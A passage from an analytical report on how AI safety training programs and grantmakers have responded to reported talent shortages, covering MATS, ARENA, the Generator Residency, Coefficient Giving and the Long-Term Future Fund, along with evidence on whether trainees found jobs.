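The new track changes who can get in. Applicants fill in a general form and take a short reasoning test, but skip the research and coding assessments that MATS gives to empirical researchers. This is the best evidence that MATS has acted on its promise about Amplifiers, and it came two years later. MATS's general advice to applicants still mostly recommends research experience, machine learning skills and published work.

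It is less clear that the track will produce the people employers asked for. In 2024, growing organisations wanted someone to help manage the researchers they already had, whereas fellows on the new track are meant to start something of their own. Successful founders would create jobs for some of the many applicants who can't find one, but they would also need managers themselves. Some of the projects are closer to what employers wanted. One mentor proposes operational work to expand an alignment research team, and Eleos, a nonprofit concerned with the interests of AI systems, wants generalists to run events and support its researchers.

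A program of ten or twelve weeks may also be too short to turn a newcomer into a manager. The 2024 study found that Amplifiers develop mainly through work experience, and that people with the right skills were plentiful outside AI safety but were not moving into it fast enough. The track may therefore do the most good by finding experienced people and introducing them to the field. At least one mentor is looking for such people, such as someone who helped a startup grow or rose quickly during five years at a top consultancy.

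The first fellows on the track were due to finish on 4 December 2026. MATS listed the track for winter 2027 in *Find your fit in AI safety research* before it could know whether any of those fellows would become managers of researchers.

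## Which other training programs answered a reported shortage, and which shortages went unanswered?

Outside MATS, training programs have responded unevenly to reported shortages. Since 2022, several courses have taught machine learning engineering. There are also many fellowships in AI governance, which covers the laws, standards and company rules that apply to AI. Until 2026, very few programs trained people to protect AI systems from theft and attack. Only a handful prepared generalists, meaning people suited to program management, operations, field-building or leadership. Founders who explained why they started a program mostly cited their own experience or conversations, and seldom a published survey.

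### Machine learning engineers

Leaders told 80,000 Hours in 2017, and again in 2018, that the movement needed more machine learning and AI expertise. Advice on how to gain that expertise came before any course. 80,000 Hours (2018) interviewed two people on its podcast who had moved into machine learning engineering, one of whom wrote a step-by-step guide so that listeners could do the same. They recommended starting the work and learning along the way what it required. One had prepared for an interview at OpenAI with a list of 50 key papers, because OpenAI wanted him to show that he could do the job's daily tasks.

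This approach suits people who can plan their own studies. A taught course came three years later. Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (2021) offered about 20 people three weeks of teaching in January 2022, with all expenses paid. Redwood does AI safety research, and Lightcone runs the online forum LessWrong. They wanted to teach modern machine learning engineering to people interested in alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

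Participants learned by writing their own versions of well-known language models, including GPT-2, and a simple copy of PyTorch, the software many researchers use to train models. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, who designed the curriculum with a co-founder of a coding school, thought people learned much faster this way because they saw the results of their work sooner. He left most discussion of alignment out of the main curriculum. In his view, alignment research on machine learning systems needed basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general.

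Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (2022) reports that 28 people took part in the first round. Redwood offered jobs to four of them, three of whom accepted, and also hired three teaching assistants. About two-thirds of the participants were students who could not start work immediately, which leaves roughly nine who could. If all four offers went to people in that group, Redwood tried to hire nearly half of them. Redwood chose the content to suit the research it considered most useful. It cited no survey of leaders, and had little need for one because it was teaching the skills it needed and hiring from the class.

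Others soon built on the course. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* advertised a two-week version in early 2023 for people with no machine learning experience. ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) drew on the same material for a six-week course in London that May and June. ARENA (2023) planned for 15 to 25 participants and aimed to prepare them for full-time careers as research engineers.

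Kathryn O'Rourke and Callum McDougall, who helped run that round, called hands-on engineering experience a "massive bottleneck" for starting a career in AI safety. University courses lagged far behind current methods, and people who studied alone often struggled. This was an obstacle for applicants, whereas leaders had reported a shortage of people to hire. Both problems can exist at once, but helping applicants gain experience doesn't create jobs. O'Rourke and McDougall did ask whether there were enough full-time posts for their graduates, and decided that there were. Recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic had contacted them directly after the course to ask about promising participants, which was evidence of demand.

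By the summer of 2026, ARENA was receiving 571 applications for a five-week course that 26 people completed. ARENA (2026) asked them to rate their skills before and after. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, the average rose from 3.0 to 6.0 out of 10. Participants estimated that learning everything alone would have taken them about 9.6 weeks. By that estimate, the course saves under five weeks for someone who would otherwise have studied alone, but it helps someone who would never have started much more. One participant thought its main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

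ARENA's students have also changed. Earlier rounds leaned towards mid-career software engineers who wanted to move into AI safety. In 2026, 12 of the 26 students had or were pursuing a doctorate, and eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships, so some of the teaching now goes to people who had already entered the field.

TARA, a more recent course, tries to reach people whom these programs exclude. *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* describes its 14 weeks of part-time technical training for people who can't leave their jobs, studies or families for months. TARA's founders were also responding to a lack of access, arguing that many skilled engineers and researchers could not take up full-time fellowships overseas.

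### Government and policy experts

Policy expertise topped leaders' list of the movement's needs in the 2017 and 2018 surveys. The surveys didn't specify where these experts should work, and later programs took different approaches. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical knowledge in US government offices and think tanks. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) offers fellowships of about three months to people who want to do governance research. Horizon began in 2022, five years after the first of these surveys, so many other influences could have shaped it.

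There are roughly 15 to 20 fellowships for governance and policy work, according to an April 2026 review of three years of posts and documents about hiring in AI safety. Its author guessed that they train several hundred people a year. Most received plenty of applications, but at least a few left places unfilled, which the author thought might mean that too few applicants met the basic requirements. If so, the problem of having many applicants but unfilled jobs starts before people apply for jobs.

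It is harder to say whether fellows have the skills that employers lack. In the most detailed public account of governance hiring that the reviewer found, Sam Clarke reported in 2023 that think tanks, other nonprofits and AI companies wanted researchers who could develop their own valuable research agendas. Some teams at AI companies also wanted people to help put policies into practice. Unpublished evidence from later years indicated a need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical understanding with knowledge of policy. But governance organisations had published almost nothing recent about their needs, so the reviewer was less sure of this part of the review than of any other, and the need that leaders named most often in 2018 is one of the hardest to check.

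A fellowship can teach someone to write a policy memo and introduce them to people in government, but some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, which a fellowship can't provide. Many jobs also require living in Washington or Brussels. A sense of political timing and the patience to accept a partial win usually come from experience, which is why employers often look for applicants who have interned in a government institution.

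One small program, the Longitude DC Intensive, aims to combine technical and policy knowledge. It planned to bring 15 technical AI safety professionals to Washington for eight days to learn how US policy is made and meet people who work on it. Its two organisers start with people who already have the technical knowledge, which takes more than eight days to acquire. The course is still much too short to turn anyone into an experienced political operator.

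### Information security experts

When Justen and colleagues surveyed AI safety experts in 2023, respondents most wanted the field to reach information security experts. Of the 19 respondents, 11 worked on governance and 11 on technical problems, including three who did both. Governance specialists ranked information security experts first on their own, while technical specialists ranked them equal with promising doctoral students in machine learning.

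This agreement makes the result more credible than a single average from 19 people would be. The order below first place is less certain. Justen and colleagues ranked academics in machine learning or computer science second overall. But governance specialists ranked current policymakers second, and technical specialists ranked policymakers level with the academics, so one would expect policymakers to rank higher overall. The groups were small and overlapped, which may explain the discrepancy. Respondents also filled in the form quickly.

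The question was about outreach, not hiring, so a high score for information security experts supported persuading more of them to work on AI rather than teaching security to beginners, who would need years to become experts. Some respondents separately proposed outreach programs for senior professionals, which would have suited this result well.

Few programs of either kind appeared. The April 2026 review found very few that prepared people to work in AI security, although large AI companies were advertising many jobs that required security skills. Regulators and other governance bodies also need some of this expertise. Its author expected new programs to be valuable but was unsure how long the need would last, because AI models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos were changing cybersecurity work.

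A few efforts now cover security. MATS lists it alongside alignment and governance in its autumn 2026 fellowship, which trains researchers rather than the staff who run a company's defences. Kairos and Constellation's *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) mentions M3, a platform under construction that will match people in AI security without giving them mentors. It may leave out mentors because few specialists have time to supervise.

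The same update describes Lateral Workshop, a free three-day event planned for September 2026 to help experienced professionals explore a move into AI safety. Its organisers say they are looking for skills in cybersecurity, law, finance, communications and other fields. They also promise introductions to employers and support after the event. The workshop is much closer than a course to what the 2023 respondents asked for, but it comes three years later and security is only one of its subjects.

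### Generalists

Chris Clay finished a selective fellowship for people who had not yet started university and expected to move on to another program, but spent six months applying without success. Clay then investigated why so few programs suited people who did not want to be researchers. In *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* (2025), Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety and found only three for non-researchers, each of which accepted 2% of applicants or fewer.

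Clay argued that this imbalance also affects the people who win research places. They are the most likely to stay in the field, and some later move into management or advocacy, where they use their second-best skills. Those who are rejected may conclude that there is no other way into the field. Clay thought that someone who narrowly misses a research fellowship, at the 94th percentile of research ability, might be at the 99th percentile for government work or advocacy. These percentiles are illustrative, but it is plausible that the best advocates and the best researchers are often different people.

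Unlike the founders of the engineering courses, Clay cited a talent-needs survey, Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, for the claim that leaders most wanted people with leadership, policy and media skills. Because that survey covered the whole movement, it is weak evidence about AI safety alone. Clay also consulted people in the field. Most agreed that non-research roles were the greater need, but they disagreed about which roles. Clay acknowledged that there was very little data.

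Clay described the survey's seven highest-scoring skills as all related to management or communications. A commenter with a lot of hiring experience replied that leadership and policy expertise are neither, and that people had already put considerable effort into training policy experts. The commenter thought nobody had built an equivalent for leadership because nobody, inside or outside the movement, knows how to train leaders well.

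They also disagreed about whom an employer should choose as a manager. Clay compared a MATS graduate who had risen from researcher to research manager with a business school graduate who had managed people at a technology company. Clay feared that employers would see the MATS graduate as more committed to the mission, even if the business school graduate had made great efforts to show commitment. The commenter would also choose the researcher, but argued that an organisation can train a researcher to be an adequate manager, whereas it can't give a manager enough technical understanding to set good priorities.

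The commenter's argument is strong for jobs that involve choosing between research projects, but much weaker for jobs running events, recruitment or finance. Programs for generalists therefore need to be clear about which jobs they prepare people for, or their graduates may lose those jobs to former researchers.

At least one training organisation had reached a similar conclusion. A commenter from ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, strongly agreed with Clay and said this was why ML4Good had created a non-technical bootcamp on governance. That bootcamp already existed when the comment appeared, so Clay's article can't have prompted it.

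In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation argued that a shortage of competent generalists limited the field more than a shortage of researchers. They based this on two years of running training programs, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. The conversations amount to an informal talent-needs survey, but the two organizations didn't publish the questions or a count of the answers.

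Their contrast between at least 2,000 research fellows a year and about 300 others is less persuasive given their estimate that a few thousand people did AI safety research and a few hundred did other work. For both kinds of work, the number of fellows was of the same order as the number of people already doing it, so by this measure the field was not training unusually few generalists.

Their account of hiring is better evidence. They reported that research vacancies often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies might attract hundreds of applicants but only zero to five who met the core requirements. These were general competence, commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of the field. They thought that organisations could hire finance, legal and personnel staff from outside AI safety, but that program managers and similar staff had to know the field to recognise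 valuable opportunities that an outsider would miss.

Both organisations had a stake in the argument, since they employ generalists and were announcing a program to train them. However, Kairos's largest program, SPAR, gives people part-time research projects under a mentor. Kairos was therefore questioning the value of expanding much of its own work when it said that the field gained less than before from each additional researcher.

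### The Generator Residency

They announced the Generator Residency, which ran in Berkeley from 15 June to 28 August 2026. They planned for 15 to 30 people and admitted 27. Residents spent the first few weeks meeting people in the field and refining proposals, then carried out projects, alone or in groups, with a budget and advice from experienced generalists. Some could continue for another three months.

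A few residents did jobs that employers often describe as hard to fill. Two worked as chiefs of staff, one for the founder of a new organisation. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten AI safety managers about their difficulties and began testing management workshops. The workshops address the shortage of supervisors more directly than a research course can, because new managers in the field usually get no training and a better manager may be able to take on more staff.

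Most of the other projects recruit, train or place other people. Besides Lateral Workshop and Longitude, they include support for university groups, an event for champion debaters and a shared directory of promising candidates. Each could increase the supply of staff later, but an organisation that needs a program manager this year will benefit sooner if a resident takes the job.

Kairos and Constellation hoped that most residents who wanted a job would have a full-time one at a high-impact organisation within a year of the program's end, by late August 2027. A few months after the cohort arrived, Kairos (2026) called it successful but gave no placement figures. It also reported that many more people were moving from research into generalist work and that other programs had followed, including MATS's founding and field-building track.

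Another was Gen Stream, a London pilot for people early in their careers. Its founders present it as a step before Generator, which they note runs once a year in the United States. They warn that a cohort may not go ahead if too few suitable people apply.

### Why some shortages attract courses

| Need | Survey | Program that followed | Delay | Purpose or reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning engineers | August 2017 | Redwood's bootcamp, January 2022 | Over 4 years | Bring people interested in alignment up to date with engineering |
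| Policy experts | August 2017 | Horizon, 2022 | About 5 years | Bring technical knowledge into government |
| Information security experts | 2023 | Very few by April 2026 | More than 2 years | None |
| Generalists | 2018 (operations, management); 2024 (leadership) | Generator, June 2026 | 8 years or about 2 | No training route for people whom employers found hardest to hire |

The length of each delay depends on which survey one counts from. Several years can pass before someone starts a program to address a need, even one that leaders name repeatedly, but the delays don't show that a survey prompted any program.

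Part of the reason is that some skills can be taught in weeks. A strong programmer who spends a day writing a small language model will know by evening whether it works. But in the discussion of Clay's article, a mathematics researcher who had worked in the civil service said that people learn to lead by taking on increasing responsibility at work and getting feedback. The researcher had once taught mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruist organisation, and all of them dropped out. On this account, technical people can learn to lead through their jobs rather than a short course, but organisations can't realistically teach technical skills to leaders who lack them.

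Founders also know that a research program will fill its places. SPAR received 6,000 applications for one round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Research jobs tend to pay better than field-building, and many organisers of university AI safety groups study computer science and want to become researchers. But Clay's three fellowships for non-researchers were among the hardest to enter, so a lack of interested applicants can't explain why there were so few such programs.

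Supervision is probably a greater obstacle. One of Clay's readers suggested placing junior operations staff at several organisations after a single hiring round, but then saw that employers might refuse because bad operations work can seriously harm an organisation, whereas a weak research project usually wastes only a mentor's time. Another participant had heard that employers were reluctant to take inexperienced operations staff. The same worry must apply even more to anyone guarding an AI company's most valuable models.

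Generator partly avoids this difficulty by letting residents run their own projects, since a badly organised workshop does less damage than a missed payroll. But these projects show that a resident can start something, while many employers want someone who will keep an existing organisation running.

Funders may also find technical training easier to judge. Open Philanthropy justified a grant for ARENA simply by saying that the program helps people interested in AI safety improve their machine learning skills. A good chief of staff mostly makes someone else more productive, which is harder to show in an application. But this can't have been a lasting barrier, because the funder, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, committed $50 million to Kairos in 2026.

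The founders' own backgrounds may explain more than any of this. Redwood's engineers taught engineering, Clay wrote about the lack of programs after failing to find one, and Gen Stream's founders describe themselves as early-career generalists who had the same problem. Leaders who answer surveys notice whom they can't hire, but newcomers are more likely to notice a missing course and start it. That would put information security at a particular disadvantage, because the people best placed to design a route from that profession into AI safety are the experts the field hasn't yet recruited.

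## How have grantmakers used evidence about talent needs?

Most of the programs described so far depend on grants, so funders have a large say in which shortages anyone tries to fix. Their published reasons for making grants seldom mention what employers say they lack. Coefficient Giving, the largest of these funders, relies more on surveys of people already doing work it values, which ask what led them to that work.

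### What Coefficient Giving pays for

Coefficient Giving uses "capacity-building" to mean work that makes society better able to handle the risks of advanced AI. Its open call for proposals, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, covers projects that bring people into the field, support those already in it or improve public discussion. Eligible projects include courses, fellowships, bootcamps, conferences, local groups, podcasts, career advice and shared offices. Grants range from small sums for individuals to several years' support for an organisation. The program does not usually pay for research itself.

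In the call, Coefficient Giving names two areas where training may be relatively neglected: information security for advanced AI models, and compute governance, which concerns control over the chips and data centres that AI needs. It suggests an online course for software engineers who want to move into security. The security focus matches the 2023 survey, in which AI safety experts most wanted to reach information security experts, but Coefficient Giving doesn't cite that survey. The survey's invitees included people from Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, so the two views may not be independent.

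Asya Bergal (2026) reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the capacity-building team has 11 staff, a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its biggest grantees include MATS, BlueDot, Constellation, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The funder publishes a sentence or two about each grant. A typical example is *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money. It gives the program, the sum and the purpose. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support 2024* is equally brief.

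| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, June 2024 | $3,382,029 | Two rounds of the program | Good Ventures |
| MATS, winter 2024–25 cohort | $2,321,550 | Fellows' research projects | Open Philanthropy |
| BlueDot, August 2024 | $4,977,548 over two years | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| BlueDot, next grant | $25,649,888 over three years | General support | Good Ventures |
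| ERA, 2025 | $2,344,072 | AI fellowships | Open Philanthropy |
| Training for Good | $461,069 | Running costs and a fellowship in EU technology policy | Open Philanthropy |

Yearly grant funding for BlueDot more than tripled, from about $2.5 million to $8.5 million. The write-up for the first of its two grants describes courses that help people increase the impact of their careers, and the second describes a mission to build the "workforce" that advanced AI requires, but neither identifies which kinds of workers are in short supply.

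Open Philanthropy's June 2024 grants to MATS came a month after MATS published its interviews with employers, but the grant description doesn't mention the interviews. Open Philanthropy had also funded MATS in November 2023, before the interviews took place, so they can't explain why its support began.

### What brought people into the field

Open Philanthropy's own surveys in 2020 and 2023 differed from talent-needs surveys by asking people what had influenced their careers. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the 2020 survey was meant to help Open Philanthropy make better grants to support such people and increase their number.

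In 2020 Open Philanthropy invited 242 people whom its staff or advisers expected to have especially valuable careers, mostly in work meant to protect the long-term future. It offered each of them $200, and 217 completed a questionnaire that typically took two or three hours. In much of the analysis, Open Philanthropy gave more weight to influences on respondents whose careers it expected to do more good. The results therefore depend partly on the funder's opinion of which careers matter.

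The survey answers suggested that influence was spread much more evenly than Rose and a colleague had thought it might be. Before the survey, they had found it plausible that a few efforts had been over 100 times as influential as the rest. When respondents rated 34 listed influences, organisations received 60–70% of the credit, books and other writing 20–30%, and groups and discussion platforms 10–20%. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40–55% of the credit given to local and university groups. Respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20, and on average thought 16 would have been best for them.

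In 2023 the funder surveyed 329 people, including staff at AI companies and AI safety organisations. When asked to name their four most important influences without prompting, 60% named something that the capacity-building team was funding. Respondents named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%). Bergal warns that the sample came partly from organisations that do capacity-building, and that people may have thought of the funder's grantees because the funder was asking.

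Few respondents named the training programs that now receive large grants. Six named MATS, seven named Redwood's bootcamps and five named the online AI safety course that BlueDot later ran, so at most 18 of the 329 named any of them. The survey therefore gives little direct support for the grants MATS and BlueDot received later. It isn't evidence against the programs either, because the answers mainly reflect 2020 to 2022, when the programs were new and small.

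Both surveys also contain much more information about successes than failures. Rose acknowledges that the 2020 survey captured very little about people who started towards this work and then left, or who never started but might have. If a university group inspired five respondents and put off fifty other students, the survey would mostly show the group's effect on the five.

A survey of influences can show a funder how to bring in more people like those already in the field, but a survey of employers is a better guide to whether the field needs more of them. Suppose a program brings in 20 researchers and one program manager, while employers have vacancies for one researcher and five program managers. A survey of influences could count all 21 people as successes, even though only two of them match a vacancy.

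Funders nonetheless cite evidence about what influenced people more readily than evidence about what employers need. Bergal relies on the 2020 and 2023 surveys, conversations with people in the field and a general argument about multiplying one's impact. In 2026, 80,000 Hours cited a survey in which an unnamed grantmaker asked AI safety employers about their needs, but none of the grant descriptions listed above refers to such a survey. Coefficient Giving may use employers' answers privately. Rose describes the 2020 survey as only one of many types of evidence that inform grants.

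### Bergal's argument

Bergal starts from what she calls the naive case for capacity-building, which is that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to enter the field has almost doubled their own lifetime impact. She accepts that this works only if people's careers can feasibly be changed, and uses the surveys to argue that they can.

Bergal adds nine personal accounts to the figures. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said that a personal grant removed his worries about money and that Apollo would not exist without MATS. At a small workshop, Max Nadeau met someone who offered him a teaching post at Redwood's bootcamp, which led to an internship and eventually a job at Coefficient Giving. Bergal says that she partly cherry-picked the accounts. Two of the nine people work at Coefficient Giving, and at least two more work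 for organisations it funds.

This leads her to think that many people who only just clear the hiring bar at large AI safety organisations would do more good by founding a capacity-building organisation or joining one early. The large organisations she names include Apollo, Redwood, METR, RAND and Anthropic's safety teams. In her experience, programs and events can change people's careers without being outstanding, but most writing and videos reach few people. She also wants more programs for mid-career professionals in the San Francisco Bay Area. Such programs would suit employers who say they lack senior staff.

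Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, agreed only in part. He did not know how many of these recruits could found or lead such an organisation, but he thought those who were able to do so should strongly consider it. Bergal acknowledged that she had no rigorous way to compare capacity-building with research or policy work.

The multiplier argument also depends on whether there is a job for the friend. Respondents to the 2024 survey of effective altruism leaders estimated that hiring their first choice instead of their second added only about a third of the value of filling the job. If a program's graduate takes a job that someone nearly as good would have taken, the program deserves credit for roughly that third. Founders are an exception because they create jobs, so Bergal's appeal for founders is more convincing than her general case for bringing in more people.

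### Objections

One reader of Bergal's post expected AI to overtake many newcomers before they became useful, guessing that about half of the people who began studying or working on AI safety in the following year would always be worse at AI research than the best AI systems. On this view, funders should already be spending less on the earliest stages of recruitment.

Bergal replied that people often do useful work within a year of getting involved, and that the objection mainly applies to programs for high-school students. Another participant argued that people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand the situation, not by doing research. The first reader accepted that the objection applied much less to policy and communications. It remains a serious objection to paying for long technical training, but a program that recruits experienced managers or policy experts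 could still be worthwhile.

Others worried that the programs supply people to the companies making AI more powerful. In reply, one participant imagined a field with 10,000 researchers advancing AI and 1,000 working on safety. If a program added 500 to each group, the ratio would improve from 10:1 to 7:1. But the example doesn't show whether a 50% increase in safety research is worth a 5% increase in the research that creates the danger. Someone from MATS said that its alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in jobs advancing AI by 8 to 1, far better than the even split in the example. This count doesn't show whether the safety work itself speeds up AI.

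A commenter suggested that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of efforts to get people to work on catastrophic risks. If so, capacity-building may have done more harm than good. Oliver Habryka, who has also made grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, answered that anyone who counts those companies as a harm must also count the benefits of a movement that had worried about AI for years. He thought it plausible, though not obvious, that the net effect was still negative. Bergal doubted that these efforts had sped up AI enough to lose the world much time. She thought that without them the world would have faced the risks more blindly and with less time for useful preparation.

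Habryka's own concern may be more useful to a grantmaker, because it applies to individual programs. He distrusts programs that mostly send people to places where they have an incentive to build more powerful AI or gain power themselves, and favours those that put people in a position to help others understand what is happening. A grantmaker can't distinguish between these programs using a survey that counts every career in AI safety as a success.

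Another reader asked why someone with ten years' experience in public health or helping homeless people should move into AI safety, and reported meeting dozens of people who felt pressured to. Someone apparently from Kairos replied that the field needs many skills besides research, mentioned two doctors now doing exceptional work in it, and granted that the move doesn't make sense for everyone. Neither the multiplier argument nor the surveys account for the good these people would have done by staying in their old jobs.

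One supporter of Bergal's case proposed that Coefficient Giving make founding less risky by promising selected founders $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if their project failed and they couldn't find another decent job. That would cost at most $120,000 to $300,000 a person, and the supporter expected few people to need it for long.

### Grants for individual upskilling

The Long-Term Future Fund took a more direct approach, paying individuals to study or do independent research. Between January 2022 and April 2023, it made 327 grants totalling $12.16 million, an average of about $37,000 each (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). Many of the grants funded other things, such as podcasts, conferences and research on biological risks.

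Some recipients got a few thousand dollars for a course, while others got larger grants, such as $60,000 for a year spent moving from academic philosophy to AI alignment, $96,000 for a year of upskilling in technical alignment research and $110,000 for a year of preparing for a job in the field. The fund also paid for a few people to take cybersecurity courses. It often aimed to pay about 70% of what recipients could earn in industry, so that talented people could afford to switch but had less reason to apply just for the money.

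The fund published explanations for a minority of these grants, in which it cited applicants' past work, references and research plans, but not surveys of employers. It made one of the grants partly because employers had too few posts. Joseph Bloom had applied for $50,000 to study the inner workings of a type of AI model. The grantmaker, Thomas Larsen, thought Bloom would do better at an organisation and encouraged him to apply to several. But the jobs were so competitive that Larsen expected Bloom not to get one, in which case it seemed good to pay him to work independently.

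This reasoning was sensible for Bloom, but grants like this can also hide a shortage of jobs, because someone with a six-month stipend counts as working in AI safety even if they have no manager, colleagues or job to move into. The fund noticed this risk at MATS, which it supported with $316,000 in June 2022. It praised MATS for having many more qualified applicants than places, but noted that fellows had fewer natural routes into supervised jobs than interns at an organisation.

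Many fellows stayed in research by applying to the same fund. Over the period covered by Bergal and colleagues, the fund made at least seven grants, totaling $461,480, for people to continue work connected with MATS. That is almost 50% more than the June 2022 grant to MATS itself. The fund was paying for both the training and much of the work that followed, though this may have been money well spent.

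There is little evidence about how upskilling grants turned out. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviewed 23 of the fund's grants, worth $803,650. Eleven had gone at least as well as expected and six had gone worse. Sempere found very little information about the other six, which had received 36% of the money. Sempere searched only briefly online, and many recipients had little online presence, so those without visible results may have done nothing or may have done work they didn't publish. The sample also included projects other than upskilling.

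A forum user later spent under 20 minutes checking on about 18 people who had received early-career grants from the fund. At least 14 were doing clearly relevant work, and the user could not quickly tell what the other four were doing. Another forum user pointed out that people who win grants are already among the most persistent and accomplished applicants. A better test would compare them with applicants the fund narrowly rejected.

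In 2023 a grantmaker asked a fund what share of its upskilling grant recipients were doing valuable work several years later, since the answer would affect how strongly the grantmaker recommended upskilling. The fund had no public answer. It was planning outside evaluations, but later said that it had commissioned some work and was unhappy with the results. By then it had become more selective because funding for such projects had fallen in late 2022. Under the new standard, it would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year, according to its own ratings.

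The fund is now closing. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) explains that few others made AI safety grants when it began in 2017, whereas several funders now pay for career transitions and field-building. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) describes a successor aimed at a different constraint, the field's "absorptive capacity". The new fund plans to make fast, early grants and tolerate failure to build that capacity before much more money arrives. This plan fits what employers have said about supervision and management better than another round of stipends would.

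### Funders on both sides of the survey

Funders take part in almost every stage of turning a reported shortage into a training program. They answer the surveys, as Open Philanthropy staff did in 2019 and other funders did in MATS's interviews. Coefficient Giving funds the organisations that run many of the surveys, including 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and MATS. Those organisations then use its money to advise or train people to meet the needs they have reported. Later, Coefficient Giving asks people in the field what influenced them, and many name its grantees.

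The smaller funders had ties to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, and Bergal chaired the fund while working at Open Philanthropy. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), she wrote that reading the fund's open applications had shown her what opportunities might exist for Open Philanthropy. Both funders backed MATS in its early years, which could have been mistaken for two independent endorsements.

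Funders have good reasons to be so involved. They read proposals from across the field, so they can notice work that nobody is offering to do. They also know how much money is available, which employers and applicants may not. Programs that train people for independent research need to know what funders will support. When a funder hears of a shortage directly, it can pay for a response within months.

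Interviewing grantmakers about talent needs can make one opinion look like several. For example, a grantmaker might tell an interviewer that the field needs more managers, and the interviewer's organisation might publish this and propose a course. The grantmaker then receives the proposal with a report that seems to confirm what they already thought. MATS's interviews were anonymous, so readers can't tell which funders took part or how much their answers affected the results.

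Funders' answers can also be self-fulfilling. In 2024, funders told MATS that they wanted more proposals on established research directions, which helped persuade MATS to favour fast experimenters. If MATS then produces strong proposals of this kind, funders may conclude that they judged the need correctly, but they would learn less about directions that nobody had trained people to pursue.

Grantees may also hesitate to report shortages that reflect badly on their funder. For example, an organisation that loses good staff because its grants last only a year might report a shortage of committed people instead. There is no public evidence that this has distorted a survey. Surveyors could reduce the risk by naming who paid for the survey and reporting funders' answers separately from employers'.

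### Are grantmakers scarce too?

In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving staff argued that the field was short of grantmakers. They made the argument most fully in May, in a public appeal for job applicants. They wrote that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that hiring one fewer usually meant leaving that money unspent for another year.

Some of the evidence is stronger than a survey answer because it shows what an employer has done. Coefficient Giving said it often hired fewer people than it planned, and it had just extended the application deadline because too few people had applied. It had also closed a call for proposals to free staff for other work.

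The $30 million figure deserves more caution. Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI in 2026, and Bergal's figures imply that it had about 33 AI grantmakers, which also works out to about $30 million each. This average doesn't show how much money would go unspent if Coefficient Giving didn't hire one more grantmaker, since colleagues could approve larger grants or spend less time on each.

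A commenter who had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, made a similar point. That fund hires people for a month or two to distribute millions of dollars using fairly simple judgements. The commenter named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving could not just fund them. The appeal's author replied that some organisations want other donors, that some extra spending falls below Coefficient Giving's standard, and that staff don't have time to reassess every grantee every few months. The new staff would probably spend most of their time finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far longer than assessing applications.

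The shortage therefore depends partly on how Coefficient Giving chooses to make grants. Its approach may well be better, especially if nobody is applying to do important work. But the appeal came from an employer that wanted more applicants, and so had a reason to stress how much good they could do.

The earlier confusion about who could meet the need came up again in the discussion. A colleague of the person who wrote the appeal had previously said that grantmakers needed perhaps six years' experience. The writer disagreed and gave examples of people who had done well after being hired soon after university, but added that Coefficient Giving could take on only a limited number of them before it needed more managers. A reader pointed out that everyone in the examples had studied at Harvard or Oxford.

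Coefficient Giving now trains some newcomers through MATS. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a fellowship with the funder's technical team, which made over $150 million in grants in 2025. Fellows will help investigate grants, look for founders and draft calls for proposals. Four of the team's staff are listed as mentors, and supervising fellows leaves them less time for their own grants.

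## Did the people who were trained get the jobs?

Many of them did, but no program has published evidence showing how many got their jobs because of the training. In an announcement to prospective applicants, MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. The announcement gives a total of 446 fellows over four years, but not how many of them the percentages cover, how MATS traced them or what counts as working "directly" in the field. Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (April 2026), a review of hiring in the field, applies the 80% figure only to people who took part before 2025.

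Evidence from other programs has similar gaps. Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 of them in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none compared its alumni with rejected applicants or anyone else.

### The published figures

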